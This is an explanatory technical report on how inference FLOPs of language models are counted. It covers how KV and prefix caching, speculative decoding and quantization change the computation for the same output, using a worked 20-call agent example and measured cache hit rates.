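# How caching, speculative decoding and quantization change the FLOPs a language model uses for the same output

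## What are inference FLOPs, and how are they counted?

A language model is a computer program that processes and produces text. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running the trained model to compute a reply to the text someone sends it. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition in floating point, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a task's inference FLOPs are the total number of operations used to complete it.

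Researchers use FLOP counts to compare methods, engineers use them to plan hardware, and some laws already set thresholds in training FLOPs. A limit on inference FLOPs would need a number that two honest parties could agree on. This is difficult because the count can depend on the serving stack, which is the software, hardware and settings that run the model. A stack can reuse stored results, guess several words ahead and then check the guesses, or do its arithmetic on shorter numbers. These choices change the amount or kind of arithmetic, sometimes without changing the reply.

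FLOPs, an amount of computation, are easily confused with FLOP/s (often written FLOPS), which is a rate. The online guide to compute accounting *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* gives the example of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and so can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. The guide also explains why published counts sometimes differ by exactly a factor of two. Chips can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in one instruction, which some authors count as one operation and chip makers count as two. This report counts two. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) notes that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, but that the measure is attractive because anyone can compute it without considering the hardware.

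### The cost of one token pass

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is called the model's width. Each layer multiplies the list by several large matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, for one token or for many at once, and a token pass is one run for a single token.

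A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token pass because of how matrix multiplication works. To multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, the computer multiplies each matrix entry once by a number from the list and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to estimate the compute needed for training, and *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) applies it to deployed models.

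The rule ignores the work layers do to rescale their numbers and apply nonlinear functions, but matrix multiplications account for over 99 percent of the FLOPs, according to the survey *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023). Papers also differ slightly in what they count in N. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because their scaling laws come out cleaner without it. They also leave out the final step that turns the last list back into a choice of token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes the table but includes the final step. For a 70-billion-parameter model of width 8,192 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, including the final step changes the count by a little over 1 percent.

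A bigger exception to the simple 2N rule is the mixture-of-experts model. The rule holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and only those count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token, so processing a token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, roughly half as many as for a dense model a tenth of its size.

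### A running example: 20 calls to a 70-billion-parameter model

By the 2N rule, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 uses 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process one token. Attention adds a further term, which the next part explains.

The model works as an agent, meaning it pursues a task over several calls and uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, between them. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. The model writes 500 tokens in each of 20 calls, and 1,500 tokens of tool results arrive between one call and the next. The parameters do not change between calls and hold no record of the task, so each prompt repeats the entire history and adds the new material at the end.

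| Call | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens written | Context at the end of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 500 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 500 | 28,500 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 500 | 48,500 |

The final context is therefore 48,500 tokens: 10,000 from the first prompt, 10,000 written by the model (20 calls × 500), and 28,500 from tool results (19 × 1,500, since 20 calls have 19 gaps between them). The number of token passes the task takes depends on whether the stack reprocesses the earlier context at every call.

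### Attention, and when it stops being negligible

The 2N rule treats each token as if it travelled through the model alone. In fact each layer also lets a token draw on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the list, or 2 × width operations. The results serve as weights for a sum over the earlier tokens' values, and that takes another 2 × width. Over all layers the attention term for one token is

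4 × layers × width × context length,

where the context length is the number of tokens that the current one looks back on. *AgentTTS* (2025) uses this formula, added to the 2N term, to convert a computing budget from one model to another.

For the running example, 4 × 80 × 8,192 comes to about 2.6 million operations per token of context. For a short prompt, the total is tiny compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹, but it grows with every token of context.

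| Context length | Attention FLOPs for one token | Relative to 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 19% |
| 48,500 | 1.27 × 10¹¹ | 91% |
| 53,400 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 × 10¹² | about 19 times |

So the last token of the agent task takes nearly twice as many FLOPs as the 2N rule gives. Pope and colleagues wrote in 2022 that one can often leave attention out of the count for large models. That was reasonable advice for the 2,048-token contexts in their main experiments, but it is bad advice for a long agent task.

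A handy threshold comes from *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023). In a model of standard shape, each layer has 12 × width² parameters and costs 24 × width² operations per token, so attention catches up with everything else when the context reaches six times the width. At width 8,192 that is 49,152 tokens. (The example model has slightly more parameters than the standard shape would give it, hence the 53,400 in the table.)

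Some texts put the threshold at twelve times the width, following Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose attention term is half as large. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several counting conventions and shows that the 2020 count includes the comparison of queries with keys but omits the sum over values. *Distillation Scaling Laws* itself counts both steps and then halves each, because a token attends only to what came before it, which is on average half of the text.

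The halving is easy to get wrong. For a model with the same number of layers and the same width as the running example, the blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* counts every token of a 1,024-token prompt as attending to all 1,024. This makes little difference at that length, because attention is about 2 percent of the total by the post's count and about 1 percent with the halving. With a 48,000-token prompt, the same choice would change the total by almost a third. A FLOP figure for a long context is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

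### Prefill, decode and idle arithmetic

A call to a model has two phases. In prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. During both phases, the inference software normally stores keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

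A token takes about the same number of operations in prefill as in generation. The operations outside attention do not depend on the sequence length, so their count per token is identical in training, prefill and generation (*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, 2025). The time per token, however, differs greatly. *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates that two H100 chips serving 64 users at once with 8-bit numbers need at least 37 milliseconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and at least 13 seconds to write 1,024 tokens, although the number of operations per user is nearly the same.

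The reason is that a chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it. In prefill, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens. When it decodes for a single user, it fetches all 70 billion parameters, uses each for one multiplication and one addition, and then fetches them all again for the next token.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves. With 16-bit parameters, which take two bytes each, single-user decoding performs one operation per byte. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) derives four operations per byte for 4-bit parameters. An NVIDIA H200 can perform about 206 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). Below that ratio, memory speed limits the program, and faster arithmetic would not help.

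Based on the figures in *How fast can an LLM go?*, the two H100s take about 10.3 milliseconds to read the parameters for one decoding step, but only 0.035 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user's token. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99 percent of the step.

Stacks reduce the waste by batching, or decoding for many users together so that the chip reads the parameters once per step for all of them. By the blog post's estimate, keeping an H100's arithmetic units fully busy takes about 295 tokens per step. At 64 users, a step takes 12.75 milliseconds and contains a little over 2 milliseconds of arithmetic, so most of the capacity is still unused. Attention in decode stays limited by memory at any batch size because the chip must read each user's separate KV cache at every step, as the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

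Measurements support the theory. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) finds that both the attention steps and the large matrix multiplications are limited by arithmetic in prefill and by memory in decode. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes decoding with a batch of 64 on an NVIDIA H20, a chip with comparatively little arithmetic capacity for its memory speed. Decoding performed about 11 operations per byte, while the chip could sustain 74. A well-engineered stack that used 80 percent of the memory bandwidth would therefore use only 12 percent of the arithmetic capacity. By contrast, Pope and colleagues used 76 percent of the arithmetic capacity in prefill with a 540-billion-parameter model.

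When inference is limited by memory speed, the processor can perform extra operations in almost no additional time. If some of them help it finish sooner, performing them shortens the user's wait but raises the FLOP count. FLOPs and running time can also move in opposite directions outside language models. When Bartoldson and colleagues split the layers of an image classifier into smaller matrices, the FLOP count fell significantly but the running time rose.

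### Model FLOPs and executed FLOPs

If a stack performs operations that the formula does not require, we can count either all the operations it performs or only the required ones. This distinction comes from the 2022 paper in which Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google presented PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model just mentioned. To measure what fraction of their chips' peak speed went into training the model, they had to decide which operations to count.

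*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) follows the PaLM paper and defines both model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs. Model FLOPs are the operations that one training step requires, whatever the implementation or hardware. Hardware FLOPs are the operations that the chips actually perform. Dividing each by the time taken and by the chips' peak speed gives model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU). "Executed FLOPs" means the same as hardware FLOPs and is the clearer name for inference.

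In training, the two counts differ mainly because of recomputation. A training step needs the intermediate results of the forward pass again to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many systems discard them and compute them again. A system that repeats the entire forward pass performs about 8N operations per token, a third more than the 6N given by the formula. Korthikanti and colleagues found a way to repeat only a small part of the pass. Their 22-billion-parameter model ran at 41.5 percent MFU and 43.7 percent HFU, so the executed count was about 5 percent higher than the model count. For their trillion-parameter model, the difference was just over 1 percent.

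PaLM's formula also applies directly to inference. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates it as 6N plus 12 × layers × width × sequence length FLOPs per training token. The forward pass accounts for a third of that, which is the 2N plus 4 × layers × width × context length from above. Calculating the model FLOPs of an inference task requires the model's dimensions and a log of the tokens it processed.

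For a deployed model, the executed count can be higher or lower than the model count. Repeated work and discarded guesses raise it, but a stack that reuses stored results may perform far fewer operations than the formula assigns to the full prompts in the log. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* states that HFU is never lower than MFU, which is right for training but can fail in deployment. Whether the model count is too high when results are reused depends on how the log records reused tokens. The definition of model FLOPs does not cover this, so a separate counting rule is needed.

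Model FLOPs are much the easier of the two counts to obtain. *RooflineBench* (2026), a framework for testing models on personal devices, calculates them with a formula because hardware counters can be imprecise. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) estimates the operations from the model's architecture for runs on GPUs but takes them from the profiler's records for runs on Google's TPU chips, so the same metric rests on two kinds of evidence within one benchmark. Outsiders may not be able to obtain either count. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that shorten long texts and scores how much they preserve per FLOP, but it reports that score only for methods with FLOP estimates. The two proprietary models in its comparison, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, have none.

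In both counts, an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. A precision-weighted count instead multiplies each operation by the bit width of its numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

### Caps per task and caps per second

An inference cap limits the computation that a deployed model may use. A regulator could impose one, or two companies could write one into a contract. It can limit the total computation or the rate of computation, and the two kinds of cap have very different effects.

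A cap on FLOPs per task limits the total computation a task can use, however long it takes. With a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the example model can make about 71,000 token passes, not counting attention. A cap on FLOPs per second limits only the rate, so a task can use more FLOPs by running longer. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same model could make about 7,100 token passes each second, or over 600 million in a day, all of which could go into a single task.

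A cap on operations per second also has to specify whether it applies to the operations a machine performs or to those it could perform. The two H100s decoding for one user could perform almost 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak, but they perform about 1.3 × 10¹³, some 300 times fewer.

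## When do two serving stacks produce the same output?

We have to define "the same output" before we can claim that one serving stack uses fewer FLOPs than another to produce it. Two stacks can compute the same numbers, print the same text, have the same probability of printing each possible text, or only have the same success rate on a task. Caching, speculative decoding and quantization do not all meet the same standard.

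### Four grades of sameness

The last step of a forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the stack then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens get picked, and at temperature zero the stack always takes the most probable one.

Suppose someone asks two stacks for the capital of France.

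- Identical bits: both stacks compute the same probability for every token of the reply, down to the last binary digit.
- Identical tokens: one stack gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8731 and the other 0.8729, but both print "Paris", and every later token matches too.
- Identical distribution: both stacks start with "Paris" 87 percent of the time and with "The" 9 percent of the time. On a given day one may print "Paris" and the other "The capital is Paris".
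- Equal success: one stack starts with "Paris" 87 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but they give the right answer equally often.

Two stacks that produce identical bits also meet the other grades, as long as they pick tokens by the same method and with the same random numbers. Identical tokens don't imply identical distributions, or vice versa. Two stacks can produce the same text at temperature zero despite slightly different probabilities, or different text from exactly equal probabilities if they draw different random numbers. Equal success is the weakest grade, and it is only meaningful for a stated task, since a stack can match another at arithmetic but do worse at writing code.

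### Why text can change at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. This happens because floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of digits, so computers round the result of each addition, and (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) adds eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

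The order in which a stack adds numbers depends on how many requests it has batched together. Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel. With a large batch, the kernel can give each core entire sums to add up. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The sum is mathematically the same, but the rounding differs. A common explanation is that the order varies because a chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the bits were identical every time.

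Users can't see or control how busy the server is, so the result appears to them to vary at random. The load changes only how the additions are grouped, and other people's text does not leak into the reply. The differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. But when the top two tokens are almost equally probable, a small shift can swap their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can diverge after one swap.

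To see how often this happens, the lab prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

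The fix made the server slower. In a separate test, one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, an open-source serving program, and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than the default. The lab had put little effort into optimizing the new kernels.

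Fixing the order of addition to guarantee identical bits can also raise the executed FLOPs, while the model FLOPs stay the same. Chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size, and stacks normally switch to smaller tiles for small batches, which is one of the things that change the order. In an example from the same post, a kernel uses a 256-token tile for a batch of only 32 tokens, so seven eighths of the arithmetic is wasted.

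A changed word can matter more in the 20-call agent task than in a single reply. The choice of any of the 10,000 tokens the model writes might be a near-tie, and a different word in a search query can return a different page. If the agent then needs a 21st call, that call starts with a 50,000-token prompt. Two runs of the same model on the same stack can therefore differ even in model FLOPs, just because the server was busier during one of them.

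### What identical bits cost now

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) formally defines a kernel as batch-invariant if, on fixed hardware and software, an input's result matches bit for bit across all permitted batches, regardless of their size, their other contents and the input's position. Two stacks on different chips can therefore both be batch-invariant and still produce different results for the same input.

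LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, based on Thinking Machines' kernels. vLLM now has a similar mode. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed both modes on two models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred on servers whose queues kept growing.

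Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, such as how to split a sum. They measured its median time per token at about 10 percent above that of the standard modes. Detent guarantees identical bits only within one deployment, and spreading the model over a different number of chips can change them. Some 8-bit quantization schemes also let other people's requests affect how a request's numbers are rounded, because they scale the whole batch by one common factor.

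*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. One attention kernel processes an entire sequence on a single core, and another spreads a sequence over several cores but adds in the same order. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard library and mostly stopped splitting sums. DeepSeek calls the overhead in decoding negligible and claims that its matrix multiplications match or beat the split version in most major scenarios. DeepSeek is describing its own product, but its claims agree with the Detent results. The large slowdowns in SGLang and vLLM seem to come more from their conservative choice of kernels than from batch invariance itself.

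Whether anyone needs bit-identical output is a separate question. Xin and colleagues ran standard SGLang on the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark at temperature zero, under three levels of load.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with the load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
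| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

A standard stack produced different text from one run to the next on a large share of the problems, but its score changed by only 0.3 percentage points. On this task, it therefore met the standard of equal success but not that of identical tokens.

### Rounding or a faulty deployment?

Anyone can download and serve an open-weight model, so many companies often sell access to the same one. Their scores can differ by far more than rounding would explain. From rounding alone, we would expect varied wording and nearly equal scores, much like the GSM8K result. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran the open model GLM-4.6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, accuracy was around 80 percent with the best providers and below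 40 percent with the worst. The gap had causes other than rounding, including empty or truncated replies and lower token limits than advertised.

Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI designed for agents, is a well-documented case. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and measures how closely the provider's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's official service, using an F1 score that reaches 100 percent only if they always agree. It also measures the share of tool calls that have the format the tool requires.

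For K2 0905, repeated runs of the official service averaged only 84 percent on the first measure. Moonshot ran the test at temperature 0.6, so random sampling varied between runs, and even a perfect copy of the service would not be expected to score higher. Moonshot accepts anything above 80 percent. In the November 2025 results, 12 of 14 other deployments passed, while Groq failed with 69.5 percent and Nebius with 50.6 percent. However, six of the 12 that passed formatted only 72 to 76 percent of their tool calls correctly, compared with 100 percent for the official service.

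vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap to its causes. An engineer ran K2 0905 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. There were three faults, all in the software around the model:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- It converted empty messages into a list, and the characters of that list ended up in the prompt.
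- Its parser threw away tool calls whose labels had a slightly unexpected form.

After repairs, the count of valid calls rose to 1,007 in the post's final table (971 in its text), and the F1 score reached 83.6 percent, about what the official service scores when compared with itself. The remaining gap was in the format measure, at 76 percent. The model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's official service prevents this by blocking any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. This changes the model's distribution to raise the success rate, so a stack that reproduced the bare model perfectly would do worse than the official service.

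Wrong settings are another frequent cause of different outputs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported to misused settings such as temperature. Moonshot now includes a maths test with very long answers because short benchmarks can miss KV cache bugs and damage from quantization.

Quantization is harder to detect than a broken prompt because the replies still look normal. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect samples from a provider and from the original weights, then test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models failed this test. A failure doesn't identify the cause; the provider may have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark.

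*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares pairs of endpoints that serve the same model at different declared precisions. Using eight replies, its method distinguished the 16-bit and 8-bit endpoints of one Qwen model perfectly, but it did only moderately better than chance on 8-bit and 4-bit endpoints of DeepSeek-V3.2. The two endpoints in each pair came from different companies, so something other than precision may have made them distinguishable.

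The test is much more sensitive with a shared random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. Ordinary rounding causes few differences, and the method distinguished 4-bit quantization from rounding almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

Buyers may care only whether two stacks succeed equally often. In August 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an index of how much accuracy each endpoint preserves relative to the company's own deployment of the official weights, which it sets at 100 percent. The company lists quantization, custom kernels and bugs as reasons an endpoint may score lower.

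### Which grade can each technique meet?

KV caching and prefix caching store results and reuse them, so in exact arithmetic they don't change the output. In floating point, they can change how the attention kernel groups its additions. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, loaded a stored cache into a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the result with a fresh prefill. All 24 tokens matched, but the logits differed by up to 0.02. With suitable kernels, the results can also match bit for bit. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled replies on each of three models with different batches and different splits between cached and new text, and every reply matched bit for bit. Bit-for-bit equality requires the stack to store the cache at full precision. When Zhang compressed a cache to 8 bits, only 16 of 32 tokens matched.

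Speculative decoding's acceptance rule provably preserves the target model's distribution. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated with speculative decoding to as many generated without it and found no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.976). Individual texts can still differ because speculative decoding uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling. Decoding at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so the tokens should match exactly, and they did on all five prompts that Chordiya ran on a CPU with 32-bit arithmetic. With a quantized model on a laptop GPU, however, processing five tokens together instead of one at a time shifted the scores enough to reorder nearly tied tokens, even without speculative decoding. Batch-invariant kernels would remove that shift, and the target model's computed values for the tokens it keeps would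 then also match bit for bit.

Quantization changes the numbers in the model, and distillation replaces the model with a smaller one. Neither guarantees the original output distribution, though a quantized model may generate the same tokens as the original at first. At best, the changed model performs as well as the original on a task, which only testing can establish.

The table compares each technique with the original model running without it.

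| Technique | Strictest grade in principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| KV caching | Identical bits | The same order of addition for stored and new keys and values, and a cache at full precision |
| Prefix caching | Identical bits | The same, and a prompt that begins with exactly the same tokens |
| Speculative decoding at temperature zero | Identical bits for the tokens kept | The same result when checking several tokens as when producing one |
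| Speculative decoding with random draws | Identical distribution, apart from rounding | A correct acceptance rule |
| Quantization | Equal success | Tests on the task in question |
| Distillation | Equal success | Tests on the task in question |

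## How much computation does caching remove?

For the 20-call agent task, caching cuts computation, excluding attention, about 6,000-fold, from 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 6.8 × 10¹⁵. The KV cache within each call, which serving programs routinely use, accounts for a factor of almost 500. Reuse between calls accounts for the remaining factor of 12, but a task may not get it, depending on how long the user pauses and how busy the servers are.

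### What the KV cache stores

In each layer, attention compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the results to weight their values. After a layer has processed "sat" in "The cat sat", it uses that token's key and value again for every later token, but not its query.

The stack can store these numbers because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In every layer, the numbers for "cat" depend only on "The" and "cat", so they stay the same whatever text follows.

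Without stored keys and values, the model's layers would have to redo almost all their work on the earlier tokens. The model calculates the keys in layer 40 from lists that have already gone through 39 layers, so recomputing those keys means repeating the 39 layers too. To write the last token of its first 500-token reply, the example model needs 10,499 token passes without a cache and one with it. According to the online guide *All About Transformer Inference*, generating n tokens without a cache takes operations proportional to n² in the feed-forward part of the layers, which handles each token separately, and to n³ in attention. A cache reduces these to n and n².

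Caching takes memory to store the keys and values. With 16-bit numbers, the example model could need up to 80 layers × 2 lists × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes, or 2.6 megabytes per token, which comes to 127 gigabytes for the final context of 48,500 tokens. Many models need much less because several queries share one key and value, and newer designs reduce the cache further. According to Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026), in *An Internet for the KV Cache*, the cache for 100,000 tokens shrank from 9 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1 gigabyte in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with these savings, no serving system can keep every user's cache indefinitely.

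### Prefix caching across calls

With prefix caching, a stack keeps the KV cache after a call ends and reuses it for later calls that begin with the same tokens. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) describes where such calls come from. Many users' prompts begin with the same system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. A chat program resends the whole conversation at each turn. An agent also resends its history, including tool results, and may start sub-agents that all share that history.

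vLLM and SGLang both reuse cached work only up to the point where a new prompt first differs from an earlier one. vLLM divides prompts into 16-token blocks and can reuse a block only if all the text before it also matches. SGLang keeps its caches in a tree, where prompts that begin alike share a path until they differ.

In *FAIRWAY*, Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues (2026) illustrate the condition with prompts that contain retrieved documents. Suppose the cache holds a system prompt followed by documents A, B and C. A new prompt with A, B and D can reuse the system prompt, A and B. A prompt with D, A and B can reuse only the system prompt, even though the keys and values of A and B are in memory. The model computed those without D in front, and putting D first would change them from the second layer onwards, because attention would mix information from D into A and B.

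A very small change to the prompt can therefore add a lot of computation. If the software that runs the example agent puts the current time at the top of every prompt, each call differs from the last one near its first token, and the stack processes the entire history again. The task then takes 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs instead of 6.8 × 10¹⁵. Putting the time at the end of the prompt would avoid nearly all of the extra computation.

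When memory fills up, the stack evicts cached blocks, usually those that have gone unused for longest. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared 14 eviction algorithms, including this simple rule, on over 20 billion tokens of traffic from two public inference services. Most of the more elaborate algorithms were hardly better, and those that favoured frequently used blocks were much worse. The simple rule does well because blocks tend to be reused quickly or not at all. On one of the services, the median gap between two requests in the same session was 8.2 seconds, and 99.7 percent of gaps were under 22 minutes. Providers may also set an expiry time, such as five minutes for one tier on Anthropic's price list for Claude.

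### The three totals for the running example

Without a cache, the model reprocesses the entire text for each token it writes. The 20 prompts contain 580,000 tokens in total, and the model processes each prompt 500 times, along with the growing reply. With a cache within each call, it processes each prompt and each new token once, for a total of 590,000 token passes. With full reuse across calls, it processes each of the 48,500 tokens in the final context once.

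| | Token passes | FLOPs without attention | FLOPs with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 292,500,000 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Cache inside each call only | 590,000 | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full reuse across calls | 48,500 | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ |

For the last column, each token attends only to the text before it. A token at position p adds 2.6 million × p operations, so processing a text of L tokens from scratch adds about 1.3 million × L². With full reuse, L is 48,500 and attention adds 3.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the cache lasts only for a single call, the model processes 20 contexts from scratch, and attention adds a total of 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

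Including attention lowers the saving from reuse across calls from a factor of 12 to a factor of 11. Without reuse, the stack would process the early tokens most often, and these take the least computation because they have little text before them to attend to. Reuse doesn't reduce the computation for later tokens, because the model must still compare their queries with every cached key.

In all three rows, the model writes the same text, apart from the rounding effects described in the previous section.

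### Hit rates in real traffic

A stack's hit rate is the share of prompt tokens it reads from the cache. With full reuse, the running example has a hit rate of 93 percent, because the model has already processed 541,500 of the 580,000 prompt tokens.

Real coding agents reach similar figures. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published logs of their own day-to-day work with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers, about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 model calls. The overall cache hit rate was 95.7 percent. In the median call, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 others and wrote 214.

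Much of the remaining 4.3 percent was repeated work. Zhu and colleagues estimated that only 19 percent of the processed prompt tokens were new, meaning user messages and tool results that the model had never seen. The providers therefore prefilled 5.3 times as many tokens as a cache that never lost anything would have required. Such a cache would have had a hit rate of about 99 percent, so a difference of three or four percentage points in the hit rate corresponds to a fivefold difference in prefill.

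Some of the repetition seems to be deliberate. The token counts suggest that providers mostly discard the keys and values of the tokens that Claude and GPT-5.5 write, then process each reply again as part of the next prompt. They mostly keep those of GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues guess that discarding them makes it simpler to run prefill and decode on separate machines. In the running example, processing the replies again would add 9,500 token passes, or 20 percent. This can't explain most of the excess in the logs, though, because the models wrote only 187 million tokens in total, while the providers prefilled about 1.8 billion tokens unnecessarily.

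The bigger cause was people taking breaks. The hit rate was 97.5 percent when a call followed a tool result, but 84.4 percent when it followed a user message. Misses began after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed. In one session that Zhu and colleagues plot step by step, the user was away for ten minutes and the next call had to prefill the context again. If the same thing happened before the 11th call of the running example, the stack would reprocess 28,500 old tokens. That would add 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 59 percent of the task's total.

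These hit rates come from the providers' own usage reports, so they partly reflect the providers' caching policies. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) rejects them as a neutral measure of how much reuse the workload allows. But for calls less than a minute apart, which make up 88 percent of the total, the reported rates are within 2 percent of the paper's own estimate.

Traffic outside coding is less uniform. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform that hosts thousands of models. The platform logged cached tokens only in the last two months, when most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their prompt, so an average hit rate would describe few of them. MiniMax-M2.5, a model used heavily for coding, had more requests in between.

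Alikhani and colleagues seem to find the opposite in traces from the service behind the Kimi models. In these traces, 58 percent of conversation requests and 65 percent of agent requests were partly cached, and the uncached remainder ranged from a few hundred tokens to about 18,000. They counted a block as cached if any earlier request had contained it, which assumes unlimited memory. Much of the disagreement may come from what each paper measures. A 50,000-token prompt with 1,000 new tokens is 98 percent cached, and the number of operations depends on those 1,000 tokens. This is almost complete reuse by the first measure and partial reuse by the second.

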